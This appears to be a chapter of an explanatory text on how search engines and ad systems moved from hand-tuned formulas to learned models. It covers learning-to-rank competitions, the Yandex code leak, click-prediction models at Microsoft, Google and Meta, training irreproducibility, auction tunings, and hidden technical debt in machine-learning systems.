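|---|---|
| One text-matching feature | 0.429 |
| Linear model trained on pairs | 0.437 |
| Yahoo's boosted trees | 0.462 |
| Winning entry | 0.469 |

Burges's team from Microsoft won with a combination of twelve models. Eight were LambdaMART ensembles, two were LambdaRank networks and two were boosted trees for logistic regression. The team tried several ways of weighting the twelve, but adding their normalized scores with equal weight worked as well as any. Second place was 0.00075 behind, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All the winners used ensembles of decision trees.

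Yahoo's own model used 2,400 boosted trees and ordinary regression on the grades, with no special method for ranking. Chapelle and Chang had expected advanced ranking algorithms to do much better, but the winning entry improved on Yahoo's model by only 1.4 percent. They suggest that the choice of objective matters much more for a linear model, which can't fit everything, than for a flexible one. Trees improved on the linear model by nearly 6 percent, which gives a rough estimate of how much ranking quality is lost by using a weighted sum.

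This doesn't settle the dispute inside Google, because the competition didn't test anything like Google's formula. A weighted sum of the features as Yahoo supplied them is a weaker baseline than a formula to which engineers have spent years adding caps, curves and special cases. Norvig's 2008 comparison, in which the learned model and the formula performed about equally well, is more relevant.

Picking the best ranking for each query from the competition's top ten entries would give an ERR of 0.497, well above the winner's. The leading rankers therefore ordered the pages differently on many queries, even though their average scores were almost the same. An engineer who knows only that a model has an ERR of 0.468 can predict little about how it will rank the pages for a given query.

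### Yandex and the leaked code

Yandex announced its learned ranker, MatrixNet, in 2009. *Yandex Data Leak* (Taylor, 2023) describes it as a core algorithm that weighted thousands of ranking factors according to the user's location, the query and its apparent intent. Engineers generally class MatrixNet as a form of gradient-boosted trees. Yandex's prize-winning entries in the Yahoo competition all used ensembles of trees, which fits this description. One of them, YetiRank, also allowed for uncertainty in the human judgments.

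In January 2023, someone posted a large archive of Yandex's source code online. Techzine reports that the files seem to date from 2022 and don't include the anti-spam code. One file listed 1,922 ranking factors, but Russian Search News (2023) counted 244 that Yandex had removed and 988 that it had marked as deprecated, which leaves 690. Search Engine Land's *Yandex scrapes Google and other SEO learnings from the source code leak* describes a wider search of the archive that found 17,854 factors in files for different parts of the system. Yandex said that the code was out of date and included algorithms it had used only for internal tests, so we can't tell from these counts exactly which factors the live ranker used.

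The archive also contained a linear formula with fixed weights for 257 factors. Search Engine Land infers that the formula made an initial selection of pages, which MatrixNet then ranked again using all the factors. The weights included +0.56 for overlap between the query and the site's domain name, +0.28 for a .com address, +0.18 for PageRank (a score based on links), and −0.25 for advertising on the page.

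A fitting procedure probably produced these coefficients, and somebody then pasted them into the code. The full value for advertising is −0.2509284637, and few engineers would choose a weight to ten decimal places. Other parts of the system look hand-made. For 315 factors there was a threshold above which the system treated a page as over-optimized, much like the cap on repeated words in the spam example. There were also manual boosts, including one for chosen sites that the code calls "vital hosts". People evidently decided which factors to compute, when to distrust them, and which sites to favour.

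Even the linear formula was hard to interpret. One factor recorded whether a page matched the country the user was searching from, and its weight was −0.17. Search Engine Land could not make sense of a penalty for a match. But a weight in a fitted sum shows a factor's effect only when all the others stay the same. If several other factors together raise the scores of local pages too much, a negative weight on this one can correct the excess. The code was also harder for outsiders to understand because it had few comments and referred to internal wikis that did not leak. Yandex's staff had those wikis, but Taylor notes that some of the people credited with writing factors had left the company.

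### What an engineer can read in thousands of trees

A single tree is easy to read but also easy to misinterpret. The first tree in the laptop example adds points to pages without links and subtracts points from pages with them. An engineer could mistake this for a rule about links, but the starting formula already gave 2 points for links, and the tree was only correcting the total based on one query. Each later tree likewise corrects the combined result of everything before it. Yahoo's boosted-tree model had 2,400 trees with 20 nodes each, or 48,000 nodes in total, few of which meant much on their own.

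Engineers usually look at *feature importance* instead. A common version adds up how much each signal's splits reduced the squared error over all the trees. In the laptop example, the split on links removed 87 percent of the error in the first tree. A split on freshness would have removed 61 percent, but the program split on links in that tree and the next two. Links therefore get all of the importance and freshness gets none. The engineer would see links at the top of her list, but not that they counted against a page or that freshness could also have removed much of the error.

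Importance is still useful for finding signals that contribute nothing or a suspiciously large amount. For a single result, an engineer can list the branch that the page took in each tree, or change one of its signals and run the model again. Later tools such as Shapley values divide a page's score among its signals. These methods all help with diagnosis, but they don't produce a general rule such as "a title match is worth 3 points", because in trees with several splits the value of a match depends on the other signals.

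### After boosted trees

In 2016, Yandex added neural networks to its tree-based ranking system with Palekh, which matched queries to pages that shared few words with them. According to Taylor, Palekh could process only 150 pages at a time, while its 2017 successor, Korolyov, could handle 200,000. Also in 2017, Yandex replaced MatrixNet with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. It later introduced YATI, a transformer language model.

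In about 2015, Microsoft Research described boosted trees as Bing's current ranker. A Google engineer's remarks in 2025 imply that deep learning has since become important at Bing. LambdaMART is still in general use, and XGBoost, a popular open-source library for boosted trees, bases its default ranking objective on it in version 3.0. This evidence doesn't show how much Bing, Yahoo and Yandex still rely on trees for ranking in 2026, or how much they have moved to neural networks.

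### Is a learned ranker harder to repair?

The Google engineer was Hyung-Jin Kim, who compared the two companies in his February 2025 call for the antitrust case. According to the US Department of Justice notes, he said that Microsoft uses machine learning to optimize very complex functions, which makes it hard to know where to fix a problem, and that deep learning has made this worse. He gave the same reason as Nayak for Google's preference for hand-crafted signals, and called it a big advantage over Bing and others.

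Kim works for Google, Bing's main competitor, and Google's lawyers were on the call. He also argued that rivals could easily reverse-engineer Google's carefully chosen curves and thresholds if the company had to hand over its click and query data. Like Nayak's testimony, his account suited Google's case. In the published notes he gives no example of a fault that Bing failed to fix, and he doesn't explain how he knows what repairs are like inside Microsoft. He also said that Google fits most of its hand-crafted signals to data by regression, which makes the contrast less sharp than it sounds.

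The way LambdaMART works gives his claim some support. Burges points out that it chooses each split using all the training data, so a new tree may make the results worse for some queries as long as they improve overall. An engineer who adds judgments to fix one bad result and retrains the model can't be sure that another result won't suffer. She can test for this, but only on judged queries. Editing a single leaf by hand would be no safer, since it would change the score of every page that reaches the leaf.

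Microsoft's researchers had a different idea of control, in which engineers change the examples or the features, retrain, and measure. RankNet cut the time for this from several days to a couple of hours, and faster training of trees shortened it further. Burges reports more than 670,000 training runs with boosted trees across Microsoft in a single year, although many of these only compared settings for the same model. With enough quick experiments, a team can find a change that fixes a fault without first locating its cause, but this gives up the kind of diagnosis that Google's engineers wanted.

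Frédéric Dubut of Bing argued for machine learning in a 2018 statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2018). Bing wanted an algorithm that ranked pages as people would if they followed its written guidelines. Nobody can judge every page for every query, so the algorithm has to generalize from the judgments it has, and he said that modern machine learning is very good at this. On his account, people at Microsoft state what they want in guidelines they can read and revise, and the model learns how to combine signals.

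Dubut offered no measurements, and Google's search team had worried about how well a model would generalize from judged queries to very different ones. He and Kim could both be right, because his argument is about how often a ranker goes wrong and Kim's is about how much work each failure takes to fix. If Bing's model made half as many mistakes as a hand-written one but each took twice as long to fix, its engineers would spend the same amount of time on fixes.

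## Predicting ad clicks: from logistic regression to very large networks

Google and Microsoft already relied on learned models to choose search advertisements while Google's search team was still ranking web pages with a formula. Search ads by then earned at least 25 billion dollars a year and supplied most of the income of Google, Yahoo and Bing, according to *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010). An advertiser chooses keywords, bids an amount for a click, and pays only if somebody clicks.

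A search engine that chose ads by bid alone would fill its space with ads nobody wants. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president responsible for search and ads, recalls in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) that around 2000 eBay bid on almost every keyword on Yahoo and other early search engines. He says people who searched for "Boeing 747" saw an ad for buying one on eBay, and no one clicked it.

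Clicks are better training data for predicting ad clicks than for ranking web search results, because the model has to predict the click itself, and each showing of an ad supplies a label within moments. The task is also hard to do by hand. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's model for search ads and gives the example of two yarn shops advertising on the query "yarn for sale", one with an estimated click-through rate (CTR) of 15.3 percent and the other with 10.4 percent. An engineer might guess which shop people will prefer, but could not guess the rates that precisely, and the rates change over time.

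### An auction with three ads

The basic auction, called a *generalized second-price auction*, ranks ads by a score equal to the bid times the predicted click probability. This score is the most the search engine can expect to earn from showing the ad once. Each winner pays the lowest price per click that would have kept its place, which is the score of the ad below it divided by its own click probability. According to Raghavan, winners had previously paid their full bids, so advertisers kept trying to guess how low they could bid.

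The figures below adapt an example from the Microsoft slides *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2010). The real ranking rule was more complicated, according to the slides. There is room for two ads, and Ad B's bid is $2.40 here instead of $2.00 to make the contest closer.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click probability | Score | Price per click |
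|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | 0.100 | $0.96 |
| B | $2.40 | 4% | 0.096 | $1.25 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | 0.050 | not shown |

Suppose these probabilities are correct, but the model predicts 4.2 percent for ad B. B's score rises to 0.1008, so it takes the top place and pays $2.38 per click. Ad A drops to second place, and its price falls to $0.50. Over 100 showings, the top place now gets about 4 clicks instead of 10, but the search engine earns $9.52 from it instead of $9.60. The error would be hard to notice in the revenue figures, even though users see a less useful ad first and both advertisers pay different prices.

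An ad model needs *calibrated* predictions, whereas RankNet only had to put pages in the right order. Of the showings with a predicted click rate of 2 percent, about 2 percent should lead to clicks. Doubling every prediction would leave the order and the prices in the table unchanged, because the doubling cancels out. But the search engine also has to decide whether to show any ads at all, and doubled scores would let in ads that don't deserve a place. Raghavan said Google shows no ads on about 80 percent of queries. Errors that affect only some ads are worse, because those ads then win or lose auctions unfairly. Training on log loss gets the average prediction right, but as Anil and colleagues point out, predictions for individual ads can still be too high or too low.

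### adPredictor: weights with error bars

Bing's managers ran competitions inside Microsoft to find the best click predictor. adPredictor, a model by Graepel and colleagues, tied for first place in the first competition and won the second on accuracy. By the summer of 2009 it had replaced Bing's previous predictor.

adPredictor is close to logistic regression. It uses several dozen features, such as the ad's identity, its position on the page and the query, and has a separate weight for each value a feature can take. Some features have around 100 million values. Only the weights of the values that are present count towards a showing.

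Each weight is a bell curve instead of a single number. Its mean μ is the best current estimate, and its variance σ² expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The predicted click probability is:

p = Φ( Σμ / √(β² + Σσ²) )

Here Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and β is a constant that represents the randomness of individual clicks. If the means add up to −1.5 and β is 1, a model with no uncertainty about its weights predicts a 6.7 percent chance of a click. If the variances add up to 1.25, the same means give 15.9 percent. Uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50 percent, which is the prediction of a model with no information.

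After each showing, the program shifts the means towards the observed result and makes the curves narrower. The most uncertain weights move furthest. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues compare an ad with 3 clicks in 12 showings to one with 30 clicks in 100. The first has a lower average, 25 percent against 30, but its true click rate could easily be higher. Bing can show it a few more times to find out. This exploration is necessary because the predictor helps choose the ads it later learns from, and it gets no click data on ads that are never shown.

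The program also adjusts all the weights together. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that Microsoft compared with adPredictor, learns from each feature as if it were independent of the others. An advertiser's account, its campaign and the ad itself provide much the same evidence, so naive Bayes counts it several times and its predictions become too extreme.

An engineer who wanted to know why adPredictor gave an ad a 7 percent chance of a click could list the few dozen weights in the sum and see how uncertain each one was. This is more useful for diagnosis than the laptop formula, which doesn't show how much evidence supports each weight. People still chose the features, which the slides call "the secret sauce".

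### Google's billions of coefficients

In 2013, Google predicted ad clicks with a very large logistic regression. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a model with billions of coefficients, of which only some hundreds apply each time an ad is shown. The model learned *online*, going through the showings once, in roughly chronological order, and adjusting its coefficients as it went.

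The basic update is simple enough to do by hand. If the model predicts 5 percent and the user clicks, each weight in the sum rises by 0.95 times a step size called the learning rate. If the user doesn't click, each weight falls by 0.05 times the learning rate. With 5 clicks in 100 showings, the rises and the falls each total 4.75 times the learning rate, so they cancel and the weights settle. If people click more often than this, the weights drift upwards.

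The largest gain McMahan and colleagues report came from giving each weight its own learning rate. If one feature has appeared in 100 showings and another in a million, both with a 5 percent click rate, their formula makes a click move the rare feature's weight about 70 times as far, because the model has less data on that feature. They measured the result with *AucLoss*, the chance that a randomly chosen showing without a click gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen showing with one. Separate learning rates cut AucLoss by 11.2 percent, in a system where a 1 percent cut counted as large.

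In some of Google's models, half of the features occurred only once in billions of examples, too rarely to be useful. The training method, FTRL-Proximal, keeps a weight at exactly zero until the evidence for it passes a threshold, so the servers don't have to store it. A simple rule that gave a feature a weight only after it had occurred a certain number of times needed more than three times as many nonzero weights to reach the same accuracy.

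McMahan and colleagues also tried *hashing*, which saves memory by letting several features share a weight. They found that it couldn't save much memory without losing accuracy, and kept features they could interpret, so an engineer could still look up what a particular weight referred to. But the engineers studied the model mostly with a tool called GridViz, which divided the data by country, query topic, page layout and hundreds of other categories, and used colour to show where a new model did better or worse than the current one. McMahan and colleagues say it greatly deepened their understanding of the model's performance. GridViz didn't explain why the model failed in some categories, but knowing where it failed helps engineers decide what to fix.

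A separate *calibration layer* corrected predictions that were systematically too high or too low. It compared predictions with actual click rates and fitted a curve to convert predicted rates into actual ones. If showings with a prediction of 10 percent led to clicks only 8 percent of the time, the curve mapped 10 to 8. The curve always rises, so it can't change the order of two ads corrected with the same curve. McMahan and colleagues caution that they can't prove such corrections will work, because changing the predictions changes which ads are shown and therefore what data is collected.

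### Facebook: trees that feed a regression

A linear model adds up the effects of its signals, so it misses the effect of a combination unless engineers create a feature for it. If sports fans click on shoe ads mainly in the evening, someone has to think of the feature "sports fan and evening". *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes how Facebook used decision trees to find such combinations automatically. Two of those colleagues, Ralf Herbrich and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had worked on adPredictor at Microsoft.

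Facebook first trained a set of boosted trees on past clicks. Each time an ad was shown, the system recorded which leaf that showing reached in each tree. A logistic regression took each leaf as a yes-or-no input. For example, one tree might split users into sports fans and others, then split the fans by time of day. When a fan sees the ad in the evening, the input for that leaf is yes, and the regression might give it a weight of 0.4. The trees could stay the same for a day or more while the regression kept learning from new clicks.

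In tests by He and colleagues, combining trees with regression did more than 3 percent better than either alone, measured by log loss divided by the loss of a model that always predicts the overall click rate. An engineer could still read each signal as a short list of conditions with a weight, but the trees produce a great many such lists, and nobody has chosen any of them.

People still played an important part in choosing the model's inputs. According to Herbrich's page *Computational Advertising* (herbrich.me), fresher data, better learning rates and better sampling each improved the model slightly, but adding a valuable feature or choosing the right kind of model mattered much more.

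### Embeddings and interactions

Trees find combinations that occur often in the training data. They are less useful for pairs of values that have rarely occurred, such as a particular user and a particular new app. Embeddings help with these pairs, as they helped RankBrain with new queries, because the model can base its prediction for a new pair on similar pairs.

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that combined a linear model with a neural network to recommend apps in Google's app store. The linear, or "wide", part used crossed features, such as "has installed Netflix and is now looking at Pandora". The neural network, or "deep" part, started from embeddings. The model added the two outputs and converted the sum into a probability that the user would install the app.

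In a live experiment, the combined model raised installs by 3.9 percent compared with the linear part alone. The network alone raised them by 2.9 percent, though it had done slightly worse than the linear model on past data. Engineers who relied on the offline test would have rejected the network. *Predictive Model Performance*, by Yi, Chen and colleagues, reports that models for ads on Microsoft's Bing often performed quite differently online from what the offline measures suggested. Offline tests can mislead for linear models too, so making a model readable doesn't prevent the problem.

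Facebook's DLRM, which Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues released in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019), gives more structure to how features interact. It converts each categorical feature into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a small network turns the numerical features into another list of the same length. For each pair of lists, the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, as in the example of scoring a query against a page. With 27 lists, this produces 351 numbers, one per pair. A second network combines them with the numerical features to produce the click probability.

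Naumov and colleagues tested DLRM on public data and did not report a gain for Facebook's own products. An engineer can inspect any of the 351 numbers and see, for example, that a user's embedding closely matches an ad's. But that match may raise or lower the second network's predicted chance of a click, depending on the other 350 numbers. Facebook's earlier system gave each leaf one weight, and DLRM has no equivalent.

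### Google's network in 2022

By 2022, Google also used a neural network for search ads. Anil and colleagues describe a model with billions of weights that trains on more than one hundred billion examples and handles well over 100,000 requests per second. It splits the words of the query and the ad into short fragments, looks up an embedding for each feature, and passes the embeddings through several layers. It still learns online, from a single pass through the data.

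The engineers measured accuracy by how well the model ordered the ads within each query. They regarded an improvement of more than 0.1 percent as significant.

| Change to the model | Gain in accuracy | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding RankNet's pairwise loss | 0.81% | about 1% |
| Learning from a larger model | 0.41–0.46% | under 1%, not counting the larger model |
| A better optimisation method | 0.44% | 10% |
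| Layers that multiply features together | 0.18% | 3% |
| Doubling the number of hidden layers | 0.13% | 36% |

Adding RankNet's loss helped about six times as much as doubling the number of hidden layers. This loss does not depend on the level of the predictions, so Google also trained on log loss and corrected the remaining bias. The second change in the table is *distillation*. A large "teacher" model records its prediction for each showing of an ad, and a smaller "student" model learns to match both that prediction and whether the user actually clicked. A prediction of 12 percent, for example, gives the student more information than "no click" alone.

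The engineers could not have worked out these gains in advance. Anil and colleagues write that improvements in the research literature rarely carry over directly, so their work has to be mostly experimental. Many dozens of engineers may be trying out changes to one important model. They know in considerable detail which training methods help, but don't claim to know what the network has learned about a given subject, such as yarn shops.

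One part of the design does separate two causes of a click. A large network represents the ad's quality, and a small one represents its presentation, including its position and whether it has an image. The system combines their outputs only at the end. Google did this partly for speed, since it can run the large network once per ad and the small one for hundreds of layouts. This separation also lets engineers change the layout and see how the prediction changes while the representation of the ad's quality stays the same.

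### From named features to sequences of actions

The models described so far depended on features that someone had named and computed, such as how many times a user had clicked on shoe ads in the past month. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta replaced many of these counts with the user's history. Their model, HSTU, reads a long sequence of items and actions and learns to predict what the user will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. At each step it learns how much weight to give each earlier action.

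The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters. In live experiments on recommendations, it improved Meta's main measure of engagement by 12.4 percent. The model also kept improving as Meta used more computing power for training, which gives companies a reason to build larger ones. In 2022, by contrast, Google gained little from doubling the hidden layers, though the two companies changed different things and measured different outcomes.

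An engineer can easily understand a count of clicks on shoe ads and check whether it is correct. When the model instead takes a user's raw history as input, any such count has to be formed inside the model, and engineers don't know where it is or whether it exists. They can delete an action from the history and see how the prediction changes, but this only shows the effect of that action for that user, not a general rule.

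*Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, a company post from November 2025, describes a very large teacher model, trained on thousands of processors, that passes on what it has learned to the smaller models that select ads for users. Meta credited GEM with 5 percent more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. Outsiders have no way to check these figures.

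An engineer who traces a strange prediction through a student model may find that it came from the teacher the student copies. The data that explain it may not be in the student's training set. Google's teacher, for example, can learn from a larger and older set of examples than its students see.

### Two networks from the same data

An engineer can train one of these networks twice, with the same design, settings and data, and get two models that are equally accurate on average but disagree about individual ads. Google's engineers call this *irreproducibility*. To measure it, they divide the difference between the two predictions for each showing of an ad by the average of the two, then average the results over all showings. If one model predicts 5 percent and the other 6 percent, the relative difference is 1 divided by 5.5, or 18 percent. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility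 and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) reports an average of 17 percent in one of Google's ad systems and 20 percent in another system.

The differences arise because training runs on many chips at once, so the order of the updates and the rounding errors vary from run to run. In a linear model these variations hardly matter, because all runs approach the same best solution. In a neural network, a small difference early in training can lead to another solution that is about equally good. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021), Snapp and Shamir found noticeable differences even between networks that started with identical weights and saw the examples in the same order. According to Shamir and Lin, more training data does not remove the problem.

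The engineers traced much of the 17 percent difference to the bend in the standard network unit, max(0, z), where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Averaging the predictions of three networks reduced the difference to 12 percent. Replacing the sharp bend with a short curve reduced it to 7.5 percent with a single network, which was as accurate as the three together. The engineers were able to reduce this serious fault because they understood how training works, without needing to know what any particular weight meant.

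Even a 7.5 percent difference is large for an auction. In the example with three ads, the predictions of 4.0 and 4.2 percent for ad B differed by only 5 percent, and that changed the winner and both prices. The auction is unaffected if two models disagree by the same proportion about every ad in it. But the results of some close auctions must depend on chance differences in training.

This limits what diagnosis can achieve. If an advertiser asks why its ad lost, an engineer can look up the scores and find, say, that the model gave the ad a low click probability. She might then trace this to particular embeddings and weights. Her explanation would correctly describe the model used in the auction, but a second training run would have produced different weights, and the ad might have won. To tell how much of the result came from the data and how much from chance, she would have to train the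 model again and compare.

Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Anil and colleagues imagine a model A, trained mostly on attractive ads at the top of the page, that wrongly attributes the clicks to position. Model B happens to start with examples of attractive ads in low positions, and correctly attributes the clicks to the ads themselves. Both predict the same click rate for the ads they were trained on, so engineers could not detect the difference from those predictions. Once Google deploys them, model A will show fewer ads, because its predicted click rates for good ads in lower positions are too low.

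To fix this, Google added requirements to the objective. Its engineers picked out unusual groups of showings, such as attractive ads at the bottom of the page, and penalized the model if its average prediction for a group was wrong. Model B meets this requirement, but model A does not. When the engineers retrained a model with such requirements, the number of ads shown per query varied 85 percent less from one run to the next, while the log loss rose by only 0.03 percent. To choose the groups, they first had to guess which wrong explanation the model might learn.

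Irreproducibility also makes live experiments less reliable. Shamir and Lin describe a new model that does well in a trial, then does badly after engineers retrain it for launch. The trial measured only one training run, and that run's success was partly luck. Testing on more users wouldn't help, because they would all see ads chosen by the same run. The ads that each model shows then become part of its training data, so the gap between two models can grow after launch.

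### Tunings: the weights people still set

The click prediction is only one input to Google's auction. Raghavan testified that the auction uses a *long-term value*, a "fairly sophisticated mathematical function" that starts with the expected revenue from a set of ads and subtracts an estimate of the harm to users, for example from ads that are irrelevant or lead to a poor website. Learned models supply some of its inputs, including signals about the quality of the page an ad links to. The title of *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) suggests that they also help score the auction.

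People set other parts by hand. Google's policy is to show no more than four ads above the search results, and Raghavan said a fifth would be a bug that his staff would fix immediately. The weights in the auction function matter more to advertisers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* quotes Adam Juda, a Google vice president, agreeing that a *tuning* is a mechanism that adjusts these weights and that tunings can affect prices.

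Suppose that the auction in the example with three ads instead multiplies each bid by the click probability raised to a power, which somebody at the company sets. Economists call this *squashing*. At a power of 1, the auction works as before, and ad A wins and pays $0.96. At 0.97, A still wins but pays $0.99, because the gap between the click probabilities counts for less and B is a closer rival. At 0.9, B wins and pays $2.28. The bids and the model's predictions are the same in all three cases. Google's actual function is secret and has many more terms, but each weight can affect the outcome in a similar way.

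Jerry Dischler, who ran Google Ads, agreed that the company has "pricing knobs or tunings". He said some launches had raised prices by 5 percent for the typical advertiser, and that this usually increased revenue. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, described experiments in which Google raised or lowered prices. He said that when prices went up by 10 percent, revenue went up by 5 percent, because advertisers cut back but not enough to cancel the gain.

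The government chose these extracts to show that Google had monopoly power. Juda preferred the phrase "better prices or more fair prices", though he acknowledged that the new prices were higher. Raghavan stressed that Google gives up revenue for the sake of long-term value when ads would annoy users. By both sides' accounts, people at Google adjust the auction and know that this can change what advertisers pay.

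Google could therefore predict the effects of changing these weights quite well, at least on average prices and revenue. Diagnosing problems should also be easier here than inside the click model. If an advertiser's price rises, an engineer can rerun the auction with the old weights and the new predictions, then with the new weights and the old predictions, to see which caused the increase. Social networks divide the work similarly, with people setting the weights on learned predictions.

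Advertisers can't make this comparison. Raghavan said Google doesn't disclose the full auction function because it is a trade secret, large advertisers would exploit the details at the expense of small ones, and criminals could use them to place harmful ads. An advertiser whose price per click suddenly rises doesn't know whether the model now predicts that fewer people will click on its ad or someone at Google has changed a tuning.

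## Hidden technical debt: entangled signals and feedback loops

Some of the engineers behind Google's 2013 ad click model later described how hard such systems are to maintain. *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper, warned that teams using learned models can very easily run up large maintenance costs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) set out the full argument. Seven of its ten authors had also written the 2013 paper on the ad model.

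*Technical debt*, a programmers' term from 1992, describes how taking a shortcut slows a team's later work, much as borrowing money adds interest payments. Engineers can find this debt in ordinary software by reading the code, but in a learned system much of it is in the data and the connections between systems, so they can read all the code and miss it.

Sculley and colleagues give no measurements and don't name a product in most of their examples. But they were describing weaknesses in their own field, so they had less reason to make it look good than Google's witnesses did at the antitrust trial.

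### Changing anything changes everything

The first problem described in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is *entanglement*. A learned model mixes its signals, so if the typical values of one signal change, training may change the weights on all the others. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

For example, a team might fit a small regression to ten pages, predicting each page's quality rating from two signals. *Links* is 1 if many sites link to the page, and *visits* is 1 if many people visit it.

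| Signals present | Pages | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 10 |
| Links only | 1 | 30 |
| Visits only | 1 | 20 |
| Both | 4 | 40 |

The formula 10 + 20 × links + 10 × visits fits these ratings exactly. Then the team loses access to the visit data and fits the model again with links alone. Pages with links have an average rating of 38 and pages without them 12, so the new formula is 12 + 26 × links. The weight on links rises from 20 to 26, though neither the links nor the ratings changed. Because the two signals usually occur together, the weight on links now includes part of the effect of visits. Removing the visit data therefore raises the score of the page that had only links from 30 to 38.

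The higher weight is a sensible adjustment because it reduces the total squared error on the ten pages to 160, compared with 500 if the team had just deleted the visits term. But the weight of 26 depends on how often links and visits occur together. If next year's sample has four pages with links only and one with both, the weight falls back to 20. An engineer who sees the drop will probably look for a fault in the link data, but the cause is a change in visits, which the model no longer uses.

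She could work this out on paper with two signals, but not with several hundred signals and a neural network. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to nearly every other choice in training, such as how to sample the examples and when to stop.

One remedy for entanglement is to train separate models and combine their outputs. This works well if the problem divides naturally, but otherwise the combination can create new entanglement. Suppose a system averages two models that are each typically wrong by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Many of the errors cancel, so the average is typically wrong by only 7.1 points. Engineers then improve the first model so that it is typically wrong by 9 points, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the unchanged second model. Fewer errors cancel, and the average gets worse, with a typical error of 9 points.

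Zinkevich advises teams to keep such combinations simple and to make sure that a higher score from one model never lowers the total. A plain average already meets both conditions, so the advice makes the combination easier to follow but doesn't prevent the loss in the example.

### Models that rely on other models

The calibration layer in Google's ad system was a correction added to a model. Corrections are quick to build, but they cause problems when teams stack them into what Sculley and colleagues call a *correction cascade*. For example, a model might predict that 6 percent of desktop users will click on a group of ads when the true rate is 5 percent. On phones the rate is 4 percent, so the phone team trains a small model to subtract 2 points. The tablet team then builds its own correction on top of the phone team's.

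When the desktop team fixes its error and predicts 5 percent, the phone prediction drops to 3 percent and the tablet prediction also drops. The other two teams must then retrain in the right order before all three products are accurate again, so the desktop team may decide to leave its known error alone. To avoid this deadlock, engineers can give the original model a signal for the type of device, so that it learns the differences itself, or build separate models.

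The desktop team in this example at least knows who depends on it. An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, the team that sends phone notifications might find the click predictions in a log and, without telling the ad team, notify users about anything above 9 percent. If the ad team then recalibrates its model so that 10 percent becomes 8, notifications about the items at 10 percent stop, even though the notification team hasn't changed anything.

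Neither team can diagnose this from its own system, however readable its model is. The remedy is to restrict access to predictions so that anyone who uses them has to register. Without such barriers, engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is easiest to get. The fixed 9 percent threshold is also a fault, since a number chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next. Sculley and colleagues suggest letting a program choose each threshold by testing it on data kept out of training.

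### Signals that change, and signals nobody needs

Many signals come from other teams, who can change them at any time. Even a correction can do harm. If a visit counter reports twice the true number, training will give it half the weight an accurate count would get, and the scores will come out right. When the counter's owner fixes the bug, visits will contribute half as much to every score as they should.

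A team can protect itself from sudden breaks by using a frozen copy of the signal until it has tested the new version. But the copy slowly goes out of date, like the table that Google's app store left unrefreshed for six months.

A signal's value can also differ between training and live use. An app may have 10 comments when the system ranks it and 50 when a program later looks up the number to build the training data. Zinkevich recommends saving the values when the system ranks and training on those. He reports that YouTube's home page switched to this method and saw significant gains in quality and simpler code. He gives no figures, but few remedies in this literature have even that much evidence from a named product.

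Other signals contribute almost nothing to a model but can still cause trouble. Sculley and colleagues imagine a shop that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new numbers in its model. Older products have both, and their predictions still depend on the old ones. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for those products fail. Signals like these build up when better ones make them redundant, or when a team tests several signals together and keeps them all because the group helped.

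Engineers can find useless signals by removing each one in turn, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it performs. If two signals carry the same information, the model does equally well when only one is removed, so both look useless even though removing both would make the model worse. Engineers therefore have to delete one and test again before deleting the other.

Incentives also discourage teams from simplifying their systems. Sculley and colleagues write that a tiny gain in accuracy is rarely worth a massive increase in complexity, and they want teams to reward deleting signals as much as improving accuracy. But in a business the size of Google's, a tiny gain can be worth a lot of money, so its ad engineers cared about tenths of a percent.

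### How the top result stays on top

A *direct feedback loop* arises when a model influences the data it will later learn from. The simplest case in ranking is position bias. Take two currency converters, A and B. Of the people who notice each link, 20 percent click on A and 22 percent click on B, so B is slightly better. Everybody notices the first result, but only half notice the second.

| Order shown | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Order after training on clicks |
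|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 20% | 11% | A first |
| B first | 10% | 22% | B first |

Whichever converter starts on top stays there. More data doesn't help, because a million further searches with A on top would only make the estimated click rates of 20 and 11 percent more precise. An engineer could correctly say that A ranks first because of its higher click rate, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that A is the better converter.

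Google had this problem with the early click signal that Nayak illustrated with the query "currency conversion". The feedback loop didn't require a learned model, since the signal only compared how often a result was clicked with how often it was shown.

Google has kept the formula for its corrected signal secret. One common correction divides each click rate by the share of people who notice that position. For B in second place, this gives 11 / 0.5 = 22 percent, the correct rate. To estimate the share, engineers can swap the two results in a small random sample of searches. A's click rate is 20 percent in first place and 10 percent in second, so second place must get half as much attention as first.

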